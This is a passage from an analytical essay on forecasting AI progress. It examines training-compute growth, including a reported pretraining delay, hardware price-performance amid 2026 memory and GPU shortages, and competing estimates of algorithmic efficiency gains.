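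Companies can also delay training for safety reasons. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not prompted by an incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to other work, including alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused its own training earlier in the year after a security breach.

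A single six-week delay hardly affects the trend. At 5-fold annual growth, it leaves compute 17 percent below where it would have been, far less than the uncertainty in a typical estimate. It may not even reduce total compute, because Anthropic could use the time and chips for post-training, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out. But if every generation took a year and six weeks instead of a year, growth would fall from 5-fold to 4.2-fold a year.

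A binding rule could have a much larger effect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would limit how fast AI improves itself and include measures to pace the frontier. If governments adopted something like this, all the leading companies might slow down together, and the forecast errors for different companies would then not cancel out the way errors for different countries often do in population projections.

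### Recognising a break

Some of the slowdown may already have happened. GPT-3 was trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If the largest runs of 2026 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute used in the largest runs grew about 1,000-fold in six years, or only about 3.2-fold a year. Training compute for the five largest models as a group has grown faster, probably in part because GPT-3 used much more compute than other models in 2020 and that gap has since closed.

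Anthropic recently gave one of the few specific figures for training compute in 2026. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes the company as saying that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, and "in many cases" considerably less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, a model from 2023, used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of these models used at most five times as much. Another user replied that the claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so larger ones such as Mythos and Fable may have used more. The compute used for those larger models, which matter most for the frontier, is unknown.

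The most recent estimates of training compute will therefore stay uncertain for some time. Poleg warns in *Frontier training compute*, a chart built on Epoch AI's database, that estimates for recent and undisclosed models can still change. Chip sales are a partial check, but companies mostly don't disclose those either, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

A trend line fitted to many years of data also hides a recent change. Suppose training compute grew fivefold a year for five years and then 2.5-fold a year for two. A line fitted to models spread evenly over all seven years would still show growth of about 4.4-fold a year, inside Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of 4 to 6, even though compute would be only a quarter of what the old rate would have produced. Detecting the change requires fitting the recent years separately, and those years contain few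 models. When Epoch AI did this in 2024 for notable models released since February 2022, it estimated 4.4-fold growth a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

Better disclosure of training compute would help more than better statistics in determining how fast it is growing. Growth at 5-fold a year and at 2.5-fold a year differ by a factor of 2 after one year, and the gap doubles each year after that. If compute estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3, the two paths can be distinguished after about 19 months. If they are accurate only to within a factor of 31, like Epoch AI's "speculative" entries, it takes about five years.

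Fivefold growth a year from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2026 would bring the largest runs to about 7.5 × 10²⁷ by mid-2028, and 2.5-fold growth a year to about 1.9 × 10²⁷. If by then the five largest models, from several developers, all had reliable estimates below 2.5 × 10²⁷, fivefold growth would be very hard to defend. One model trained with less compute would not be enough evidence, as GPT-5 showed. Chip sales that kept growing by less than 2.5-fold a year after Rubin chips were shipping in volume would be an earlier warning, especially if data centers such as Hyperion also opened late.

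Fivefold growth a year is a reasonable central guess for perhaps the next two years, because the data center sites exist or are under construction and lenders have committed much of the money. About 2.5- to 3.5-fold is a better guess for the years after that, once training runs stop getting longer and growth depends on chip supply. Beyond 2030 the past rate is a poor guide, because sustaining it would take more money than anyone has yet shown they can raise.

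## Whether hardware price-performance improves steadily

Price-performance determines how much more compute developers can buy once their budgets stop growing so fast. It has a longer history than any other AI series, and since 2023 it has grown about 49 percent a year, compared with fivefold for training compute. It is harder to project than its long history and slower growth suggest, because the average improves mainly when buyers move to a new generation of chips, and in 2026 shortages made many customers pay more for the same chip than they had a year earlier.

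### Which price and which performance

Our World in Data divides a chip's speed by its launch price, so its figure for a chip stays the same even if a shortage later doubles the price. Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid around the time each chip began to ship in volume. It lowers its estimate for Nvidia's H100 from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 but uses a single fixed price for each of the other chips. Both series therefore miss most price changes after launch. Rental prices reflect those changes, but they also cover the server, electricity, the building and the owner's profit.

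Both series use peak speeds, but how much of that speed a customer gets depends on software, memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI now also measures capacity for running AI agents, taking memory and links into account. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year by that measure, compared with 2.6-fold in plain 8-bit operations. Both figures count the same chips, so buyers who run agents got much better value than peak speed suggests.

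The measured improvement from one chip generation to the next can also depend on the number format and on whether single chips or whole clusters are compared. In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, both Blackwell chips, offered 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, from the earlier Hopper generation. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, compared whole clusters and found that the better Hopper chips reach about 70 percent of Blackwell's price-performance for training, which makes Blackwell only about 1.4 times as good.

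Epoch AI's prices cover the chip and the memory mounted with it, but not the rest of the server or the network. Suppose chips make up half the cost of a computing cluster. If chip price-performance rises by 49 percent and the other costs per unit of computing stay the same, the price-performance of the whole cluster rises by 20 percent. If those other costs rise by a third, the cluster's price-performance stays about the same.

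Chip prices are also far above manufacturing costs. Epoch AI estimates that the components for chips from four designers cost roughly $53 billion in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion that year on the chips in Epoch's price series, which covers a few more designers, so components made up little more than a quarter of the price. If suppliers halved the gap between price and component cost, price-performance would rise by more than 50 percent, or about a year's normal progress, without any technical advance.

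### The long record

The economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of computing back to the nineteenth century, when people calculated by hand. He found that progress sped up sharply around the Second World War. Farmer and Lafond cite his work among studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement over long periods. They suggest a constant growth rate may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

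Epoch AI found in 2022 that the performance per dollar of graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 had doubled about every 2.5 years, or grown 32 percent a year. Growth appears faster in its newer data. In 2025 dollars, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, but it is roughly 200 times as powerful. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high, a gain of 49 percent a year over nine years, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2023.

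The agreement is encouraging, though it rests on only two chips. It is unclear whether progress has sped up since the 2022 study or the newer figures are higher because they include gains from shorter number formats. The difference matters for long forecasts, since over ten years, growth of 32 percent a year gives a 16-fold gain and 49 percent a 54-fold gain.

### Two forecasts made a year apart

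An individual chip's price-performance changes little after launch. The H100's rose about 25 percent between early 2023 and late 2025. The average across all chips bought rose much more because buyers switched to newer ones. H100s and the closely related H200s fell from 70 percent of spending in the second quarter of 2024 to 1 percent at the end of 2025, when Blackwell chips accounted for 79 percent.

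The improvement also varies from one generation to the next. In early 2023 an H100 gave 27 percent more performance per dollar than the A100 it replaced. In late 2024 a GB200 gave 91 percent more than an H100.

Suppose one forecaster in mid-2024 and another in mid-2025 each assumed that the previous year's growth would continue. The table uses averages calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures.

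| Starting point | Growth rate used | Starting level | Forecast for mid-2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2024 | 13% | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| Mid-2025 | 101% | 1.96 | 65 |
| End of 2025, using the fit to all 12 quarters | 49% | 2.3 | 14 |

The two forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of 33. Buyers reached the earlier forecast's 2030 level around mid-2025. The later forecast was already 20 percent too high by the end of 2025, because growth slowed to an annual rate of 40 percent in the second half of the year.

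A shift in spending from one chip to another can also change the average. Google's TPU v6e scored 5.9 at the end of 2025, compared with 2.3 for Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices Google's chips without a margin like Nvidia's. If buyers moved 10 percent of all spending from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, the average would rise by 15 percent, although neither chip had improved. The recent jump in Broadcom's shipments of Google chips may be the start of such a shift.

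### A five-year range with borrowed volatility

Epoch AI's series has only two yearly changes, too few for Farmer and Lafond's error formula to give a finite result. Chips bought in 2024 were 23 percent better value than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91 percent better value than those bought in 2024.

A forecaster can instead borrow the volatility of older hardware, which was 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM memory chips. This range seems sensible, because Farmer and Lafond's line relating volatility to speed of improvement gives 0.32 for a technology that improves by 49 percent a year. If the forecaster treats the borrowed volatility K as known, the typical logarithmic error simplifies to K × √(τ + τ²/*m*), where τ is the forecast horizon in years and *m* is the length of the record, here 2.75 years. At 49 percent a year, the central forecast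 is a 7.3-fold gain after five years.

| Volatility borrowed from | Typical error after 5 years | Range | Timing error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors | 2.5× | 3.0× to 18× | 2.3 years |
| Hard disks | 3.3× | 2.2× to 24× | 3.0 years |
| DRAM | 4.2× | 1.8× to 31× | 3.6 years |

About one outcome in three should fall outside these ranges. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent a year implies a much narrower range, a gain of 4.7 to 12.6 times over five years. That interval comes from resampling the same twelve quarters, so it can't account for kinds of chip generation or shortage that didn't occur in those quarters.

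Most of the variance in the table comes from the short record rather than from future shocks. If the nine years from the P100 to the GB300 are a fair guide to the average rate, *m* rises to 9 and the range calculated with transistor volatility narrows to 3.8 to 14 times.

The random walk may also be too pessimistic, because it treats every bad year as a permanent loss. If new chips arrive on a fixed schedule, a flat year is a wait for the next chip. A forecast that starts in a flat year will then be too low by about one generation's gain, however long the horizon. But if a late chip delays all the chips after it, the losses accumulate. The older series don't settle which pattern holds, because in Farmer and Lafond's estimates good and bad years tended to slightly reverse for hard disks but slightly carry over for transistors and DRAM.

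### Memory prices in 2025 and 2026

DRAM had become about 36 percent cheaper each year in Farmer and Lafond's data, but its price rose sharply in late 2025. In October, the market research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for the quarter's increase in contract prices from 8–13 percent to 18–23 percent (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025). Large buyers negotiate these prices with manufacturers. Samsung's average DRAM price rose by about 40 percent that quarter, according to Evertiq (2026).

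Samsung's average includes some specialised memory, so the comparison is loose, but by that measure the original forecast of the new price was 21 percent too low after one quarter. That error is larger than the mean error of 17 percent in projections of a country's population 30 years ahead.

TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast a record rise of 90–95 percent in contract prices in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce expected further rises of 58–63 percent in the second quarter and 13–18 percent in the third. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast of 10–15 percent for the fourth. If prices rose by the midpoint of each forecast, they quadrupled in a year, undoing about three years of average decline.

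That departs from DRAM's old downward trend by nearly five times the typical yearly amount. The measures differ because Farmer and Lafond used yearly costs adjusted for inflation, but the normal distribution in their model would produce such a shock less than once in a million years. They had found little evidence of extreme errors in their data. Their formula is a good guide to ordinary years, but not to a year like 2026.

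Forecasters don't expect the rise in DRAM prices to reverse soon. The 2027 forecasts in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) add up to a further rise of about 19 percent. Supply forecasts differ more. Industry sources cited in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expect leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over two or three quarters. TrendForce expects the amount of memory shipped to keep growing, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). It also notes that long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of all purchases.

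Memory is now expensive enough to affect the total cost of AI hardware. TrendForce expects HBM4, the fast memory used in the next AI chips, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. A chip with 250 gigabytes (2,000 gigabits) would then contain $6,000 to $11,000 of memory, compared with $26,000 for an entire H100 in 2025.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, and that their total spending will grow by half in 2027. These figures imply that the companies will spend about 9 percent less on everything else in 2027, including processors and buildings. That is hard to believe given how much they are building, but even a much smaller shift toward memory would leave less money for processors.

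### What customers pay to rent a chip

Rental prices fell for two years before they rose. IntuitionLabs reports that an index of H100 rents from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis dropped from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026. For renters, price-performance in effect grew about 46 percent a year, though the chip was unchanged. Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data tracks these prices, recalls in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that people saw no need for a price index because they thought compute prices would "keep going down forever".

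SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most of the industry had expected H100 rents to drop further as Blackwell chips arrived. A renter who signed in March got 28 percent less computing per dollar than one who signed in October, a loss of about ten months of progress at the usual rate. Some customers renewed at the rates they had first agreed two or three years earlier.

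SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI agents and for image and video generation, and partly to memory. Server makers raised prices by much more than their component costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which made the shortage worse.

Rents rose fastest for the newest chips. Tunguz, a venture investor, reports that the rent of a B200, a Blackwell chip, went from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks in spring 2026. Its premium over the previous generation grew from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour, or from 14 percent to 57 percent, so its advantage in performance per dollar shrank by more than a quarter. A forecaster who used purchase prices to estimate the improvement between generations would have missed this.

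Prices were still rising in the autumn. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's price for one prepaid H100 product rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October. The rise is harder to measure across the whole market. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the $2.74 transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same month. SemiAnalysis warns that providers often leave advertised prices unchanged for long periods and then change them abruptly, and that most customers negotiate contracts privately.

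*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median advertised price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But that group includes both B200s and cheap gaming cards, so a change in which chips providers list could account for part of the rise.

So scarcity reversed the fall in rents. There is less evidence on purchase prices. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from a company that rents out GPUs, found single H100 cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, before the worst of the shortage, with a price of $26,000. The H100 had therefore probably stopped getting cheaper, although Epoch AI's figure reflects large orders rather than single cards. A company that replaced its H100s with Blackwell chips could still have got more computing per dollar.

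### How steady is it?

The best argument for calling price-performance the steadiest AI series is that engineers have kept improving chips through many generations and for many kinds of customer. No single company could stop this progress by changing its training plans. Price-performance also grows slowly, which keeps errors in its projected level fairly small. After five years, projections from the two ends of Epoch AI's interval for its growth rate differ by a factor of 2.7, compared with more than 7 for training compute.

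Price-performance compares less favorably with training compute when forecast errors are measured in time. A twofold error equals 1.7 years of progress in price-performance but only five months in training compute. A planner's estimate of when a given amount of computing will become affordable could easily be off by two or three years.

The series also looks steadier over longer forecasts. If it is as volatile as the series for transistors and the record covers nine years, the typical error falls from 63 percent of the expected change after one year to 34 percent after five and 28 percent after ten. A forecast to the mid-2030s can reasonably assume growth of 30 to 50 percent a year, though the two ends of that range differ fourfold by then. For the next year or two, chip launch dates and the state of the memory market are better guides than any average growth rate.

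Supplier pricing is the harder problem, because a shortage can last longer than a chip generation. Epoch AI argues that if current trends continue, demand will outgrow supply and push up the price of access to the most capable models. Nvidia and the memory makers could then keep much of the gain from better chips as profit, leaving customers with little improvement in price-performance even though engineers were still improving chips at the old rate.

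Nvidia's next chip generation, Rubin, will be a good test if someone records what buyers pay for whole servers each quarter instead of assigning each chip one price. Rental forecasts can be scored sooner. Silicon Data now publishes a forward curve, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as the industry's collective expectation of future GPU rents, and anyone can compare it with later prices.

If price-performance improves by 36 to 66 percent a year, the average chip bought at the end of 2027 would offer 4.3 to 6.4 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. A multiple in that range, along with falling rents, would suggest that the 2026 shortage was temporary. A multiple below 3 would mean that price-performance had improved by less than 14 percent a year despite a new generation of chips, and forecasters would then need to model supplier pricing separately.

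## Whether algorithmic efficiency can be measured well enough to project

Anyone can calculate a chip's price-performance from its price and specification sheet. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because it compares the compute that old and new methods need to reach the same level of ability. The figure for the old methods is usually hypothetical, since nobody uses five-year-old methods to train a model as capable as today's.

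Outsiders often lack the figure for the new methods too. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, explains that estimating algorithmic progress requires each model's training compute, capability and release date, and that good data on the first two are scarce. Ho prefers the term "software progress", because better training data also reduce the compute needed to reach a given score, and most estimates can't separate the effects of data and algorithms.

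### Five ways to infer the rate

The most direct method is to train newer models until they match an old one, then compare the compute. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown did this with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, matching its performance took 44 times less compute. The compute required had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had grown 1.7-fold a year. The comparison uses only models that were actually trained, but it only measures progress at a level of performance that AlexNet had reached seven years earlier.

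Language models allow a similar check. Nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold drop in seven years. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes about a sixfold drop to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold drop averages 1.9-fold a year, and the essay tentatively attributes more of it to better data than to better learning algorithms.

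Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a broader experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model design and one public collection of text, then trained small models using combinations of the two. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a 30,000th of the compute used to train GPT-3. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, and the newest design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using both together made training only about 15 times as efficient, a gain of 1.57-fold a year, compared with the 44 times given by multiplying the separate gains.

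A second method fits an equation to many past models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in 2024 with hundreds of language models. They measured performance by loss, the size of a model's errors in predicting text. In simplified form, they assumed

loss = E + A / (C × e^(*gt*))^α

where C is training compute, *t* is the date in years, E is a floor that no model can get below, and A and α are constants. The term e^(*gt*) makes each year of progress equivalent to multiplying compute by e^*g*. Their best estimate of *g* was about 1.04, so efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year and the compute needed for a given loss halved every eight months.

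Compute rose over time in these data, so it is hard to separate the effect of larger models from that of newer methods. The equation also assumes that every developer's methods are equally good at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result badly, and Ho accepts that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid the first problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. They used capability scores built in the same way as the ECI. Models in one family, trained by the same recipe at different sizes, differ mainly in compute, so the slope of their scores against the logarithm of compute shows what compute alone can buy. Call this slope *k*, and call the yearly improvement that compute doesn't explain Δ*b*. Efficiency then grows each year by a factor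 of

e^(Δ*b*/*k*)

With Δ*b* at 0.297 and *k* at 0.168, efficiency grows about sixfold a year. But this estimate is based on only three suitable model families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. LLaMA 2 gave fourfold growth a year and LLaMA 3.1 gave 20-fold. The slope for LLaMA 3.1 was unusually shallow, so more of the improvement was attributed to better methods. Tracking the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models raised the central estimate to ninefold.

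The third method is to replace a modern model's components one at a time with their older equivalents and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, whereas multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7.

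A fourth method estimates algorithmic efficiency from prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling. They then narrowed the estimate to models with public weights, which anyone can run, so competition should keep profit margins thin. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they found that efficiency grew about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the figure at 3.2-fold, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

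This figure is for running models rather than training them. Developers can make running cheaper through distillation, which uses a large model's answers to train a small one. Raw prices also fell much faster for the strongest models on one science test (31-fold a year) than for the weakest (1.7-fold).

The fifth method tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach each level of ability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 16- or 60-fold growth in efficiency a year, depending on how the results are averaged.

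| Source | Method | What it measures | Growth per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | Retraining to an old score | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Patel and Han | Retraining to an old score | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Scaling law with a time term | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5–64× |
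| Ho and colleagues | Capability score with compute removed | Training of the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Removing innovations | Pretraining, 2012–2023, compared with an LSTM | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference prices | Running open models, 2024–2025 | About 3× | 1.5–6.8× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |

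The ranges were derived in different ways. Patel and Han's is one standard deviation and covers little beyond the noise in their runs. The range for removing innovations comes from varying a single assumption, and the last is Scher's own judgement. Even the range for a single study can depend on who reports it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports 2- to 6-fold growth from the 2024 scaling-law study, while the much wider interval in the table comes from a later calculation with updated data.

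*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several of the central estimates are near threefold mostly by coincidence, because they describe different things, and that Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year may count some gains twice. For example, suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their peak speed it can use drops from 60 to 40 percent. Its engineers then get the share back to 60 percent. If the company calls this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same improvement twice.

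### Gains that grow with compute

The 2024 study implied that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found far smaller gains in their small models. Even after they added published estimates for the changes they hadn't tested, the total was less than 100-fold.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. For Transformers, the loss above the floor fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093, and for LSTMs to the power −0.067. The Transformer's curve is steeper, so its advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the curves are extended to 2017 computing budgets, an LSTM would need about 77 times as much.

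Another change also mattered more at larger scales. In 2022, researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The correction, called Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it, improved efficiency only slightly at small scale but several-fold at large scale.

At a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain as

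352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The first of these rounded factors is for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the second is for Chinchilla scaling, and the third is for all improvements whose value doesn't depend on scale. In logarithmic terms, the first two make up 88 percent of the total. The figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the estimate. Better data, better tokenization, many small innovations or an error in the estimate could explain the difference.

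The yearly rates differ less than the totals. A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is 2.1-fold a year, and a 22,000-fold gain over the same period would be 2.5-fold a year. At the 2024 study's rate of 2.8-fold a year, a 22,000-fold gain would take under ten years.

The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this extrapolation matters by raising and lowering the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent. With the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The 2024 study's figure is inside that range, so the experiments can't rule it out.

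These results are better evidence that scale matters than of how much it matters. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that the 88 percent may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a fixed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Other studies put that gain at 7- to 20-fold at large scales and found that it grows with compute.

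### What happens if compute growth slows

If some methods improve efficiency more at larger scales, measured efficiency can rise in years when nobody invents a new method. Suppose Transformers are 10 times as efficient as LSTMs at one scale and 100 times at a much larger one. A developer who adopts Transformers and then only scales them up will seem to have made a further tenfold algorithmic gain.

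The measured rate therefore depends on which older architecture is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays twofold. A forecaster could correctly predict that efficiency will keep rising relative to LSTMs without learning whether next year's methods will be better than this year's.

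Past efficiency growth has mostly been extrapolated by the calendar, as if each year brought the same gain regardless of compute. To see what that assumption is worth, suppose efficiency has tripled each year while compute grew fivefold, and that a share *s* of the efficiency growth, measured in logarithms, followed compute. If compute now grows by a factor of *c* a year, efficiency grows by

3^(1 − *s* + *s* × ln *c* / ln 5)

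| Share that followed compute | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2.5× a year | Compute stops growing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| Half | 3.0× | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| 88 percent | 3.0× | 2.0× | 1.1× |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. Although 88 percent of the gain came from innovations that depend on scale, part of that gain arrived as soon as developers adopted them. Forethought's figures, based on an earlier version of the same research, are a better guide. They show a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 at the compute levels developers used, but a 155-fold gain with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. By that comparison, about half of the gain, on a log scale, depended on larger compute budgets.

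The difference is large over five years, a normal forecasting horizon. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold a year and the last row were right, efficiency would rise 30-fold in that time. A forecaster who foresaw the slowdown in compute but still expected efficiency to triple each year would predict a 243-fold rise, about eight times too high. If the middle row were right, the forecast would be about three times too high.

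Some evidence weighs against a close link to compute. Ho points out that models improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explain this more easily. Filtering data may even help large models less. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can absorb almost anything. So gains from new designs may be larger at the frontier than in small experiments, while gains from cleaner data may be smaller.

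Forethought adds that if algorithmic progress is linked to compute, past rates could overstate or understate future progress. Researchers with larger budgets might find methods that look useless in small experiments, and nobody knows how many such methods there are.

### The dispute over 60-fold progress

Scher's estimate covers models released from 2023 to 2025. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time and took its slope as the yearly rate of progress at that score.

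The rates ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. Their geometric mean, using weights that Scher chose by judgement, was close to 60-fold.

Trend lines through so few points can produce absurd results. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Much of the difference could come from one company being less efficient than the other.

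A critic of Scher's post made a similar objection to the main result, arguing that it depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. He said their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models with normal efficiency would seem to show rapid progress. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold.

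The critic withdrew the claim that the two models explained the result, but noted that dropping these two data points still changed it a lot. He also thought the method was unreliable because its answers varied so widely, and that newer models might do better on benchmarks partly because developers had trained them for those tests. Scher replied that he had little confidence in the exact number, but that even the lower results were mostly well above threefold. His overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

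Scher and the critic then made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher expected that a year later some model would match its score with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The critic expected 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a 13-fold reduction. They disagreed more about how much of such a reduction counts as algorithmic progress.

Whether algorithmic efficiency can be measured well enough to project depends on what is being forecast. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because the first model to reach a level of ability can help train others to match it. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability with 3 percent of its training compute, a 33-fold saving that excludes the compute used to train the original. A regulator estimating how soon small developers could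 copy a dangerous model should count that saving, but someone forecasting the best model of 2030 should not multiply frontier compute by it, because there will be no better model to copy.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator would have to lower the threshold after one year to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the slow rate, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ at the fast one, to keep covering the same abilities.

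### How quickly a wrong rate becomes a wrong forecast

At 2-fold growth a year, efficiency rises 32-fold in five years. At 3-fold growth it rises 243-fold, which is 7.6 times as much.

Errors in the starting population are smaller than the uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency. They averaged 3.3 percent per country in the projections that the National Research Council reviewed, and reached about 40 percent in Nigeria. The gap between twofold and threefold annual growth in efficiency is 50 percent after one year and compounds after that.

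Estimates still disagree when the comparison is restricted to pretraining. Patel and Han's 1.57-fold a year and the 2024 study's 2.8-fold differ by a factor of 19 when compounded over five years. AI researchers therefore disagree about how much more efficient today's methods are than those of five years ago, whereas demographers disagree about how many children people will have but can at least count the people alive today.

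The error looks smaller when measured as a delay. If a forecaster expects efficiency to grow threefold a year and it grows twofold, efficiency reaches the five-year forecast 2.9 years late. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute reaches its forecast only 0.9 years late, because training compute accounts for most of its growth. As compute growth slows, the same error about efficiency causes a longer delay.

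A forecaster also can't use Farmer and Lafond's method to put a range around the projection, because their formula needs a series of yearly changes and researchers have mostly estimated one average rate for a whole period. From the few details available, progress seems to have been uneven. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the logarithmic gain up to 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Reasoning models then brought roughly another tenfold gain on some benchmarks, equal to about two years of progress at threefold a year, but they were also more expensive to run.

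### Data that would narrow the range

Research from the second half of 2026 has not settled how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Patel and Han made a new measurement, but only for small models. Tadepalli pooled four earlier estimates to get 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Ho's guess in February was 10-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, partly because he included the later stages of training that most studies leave out. As of late November, Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which collects its work on the subject, lists no newer estimate.

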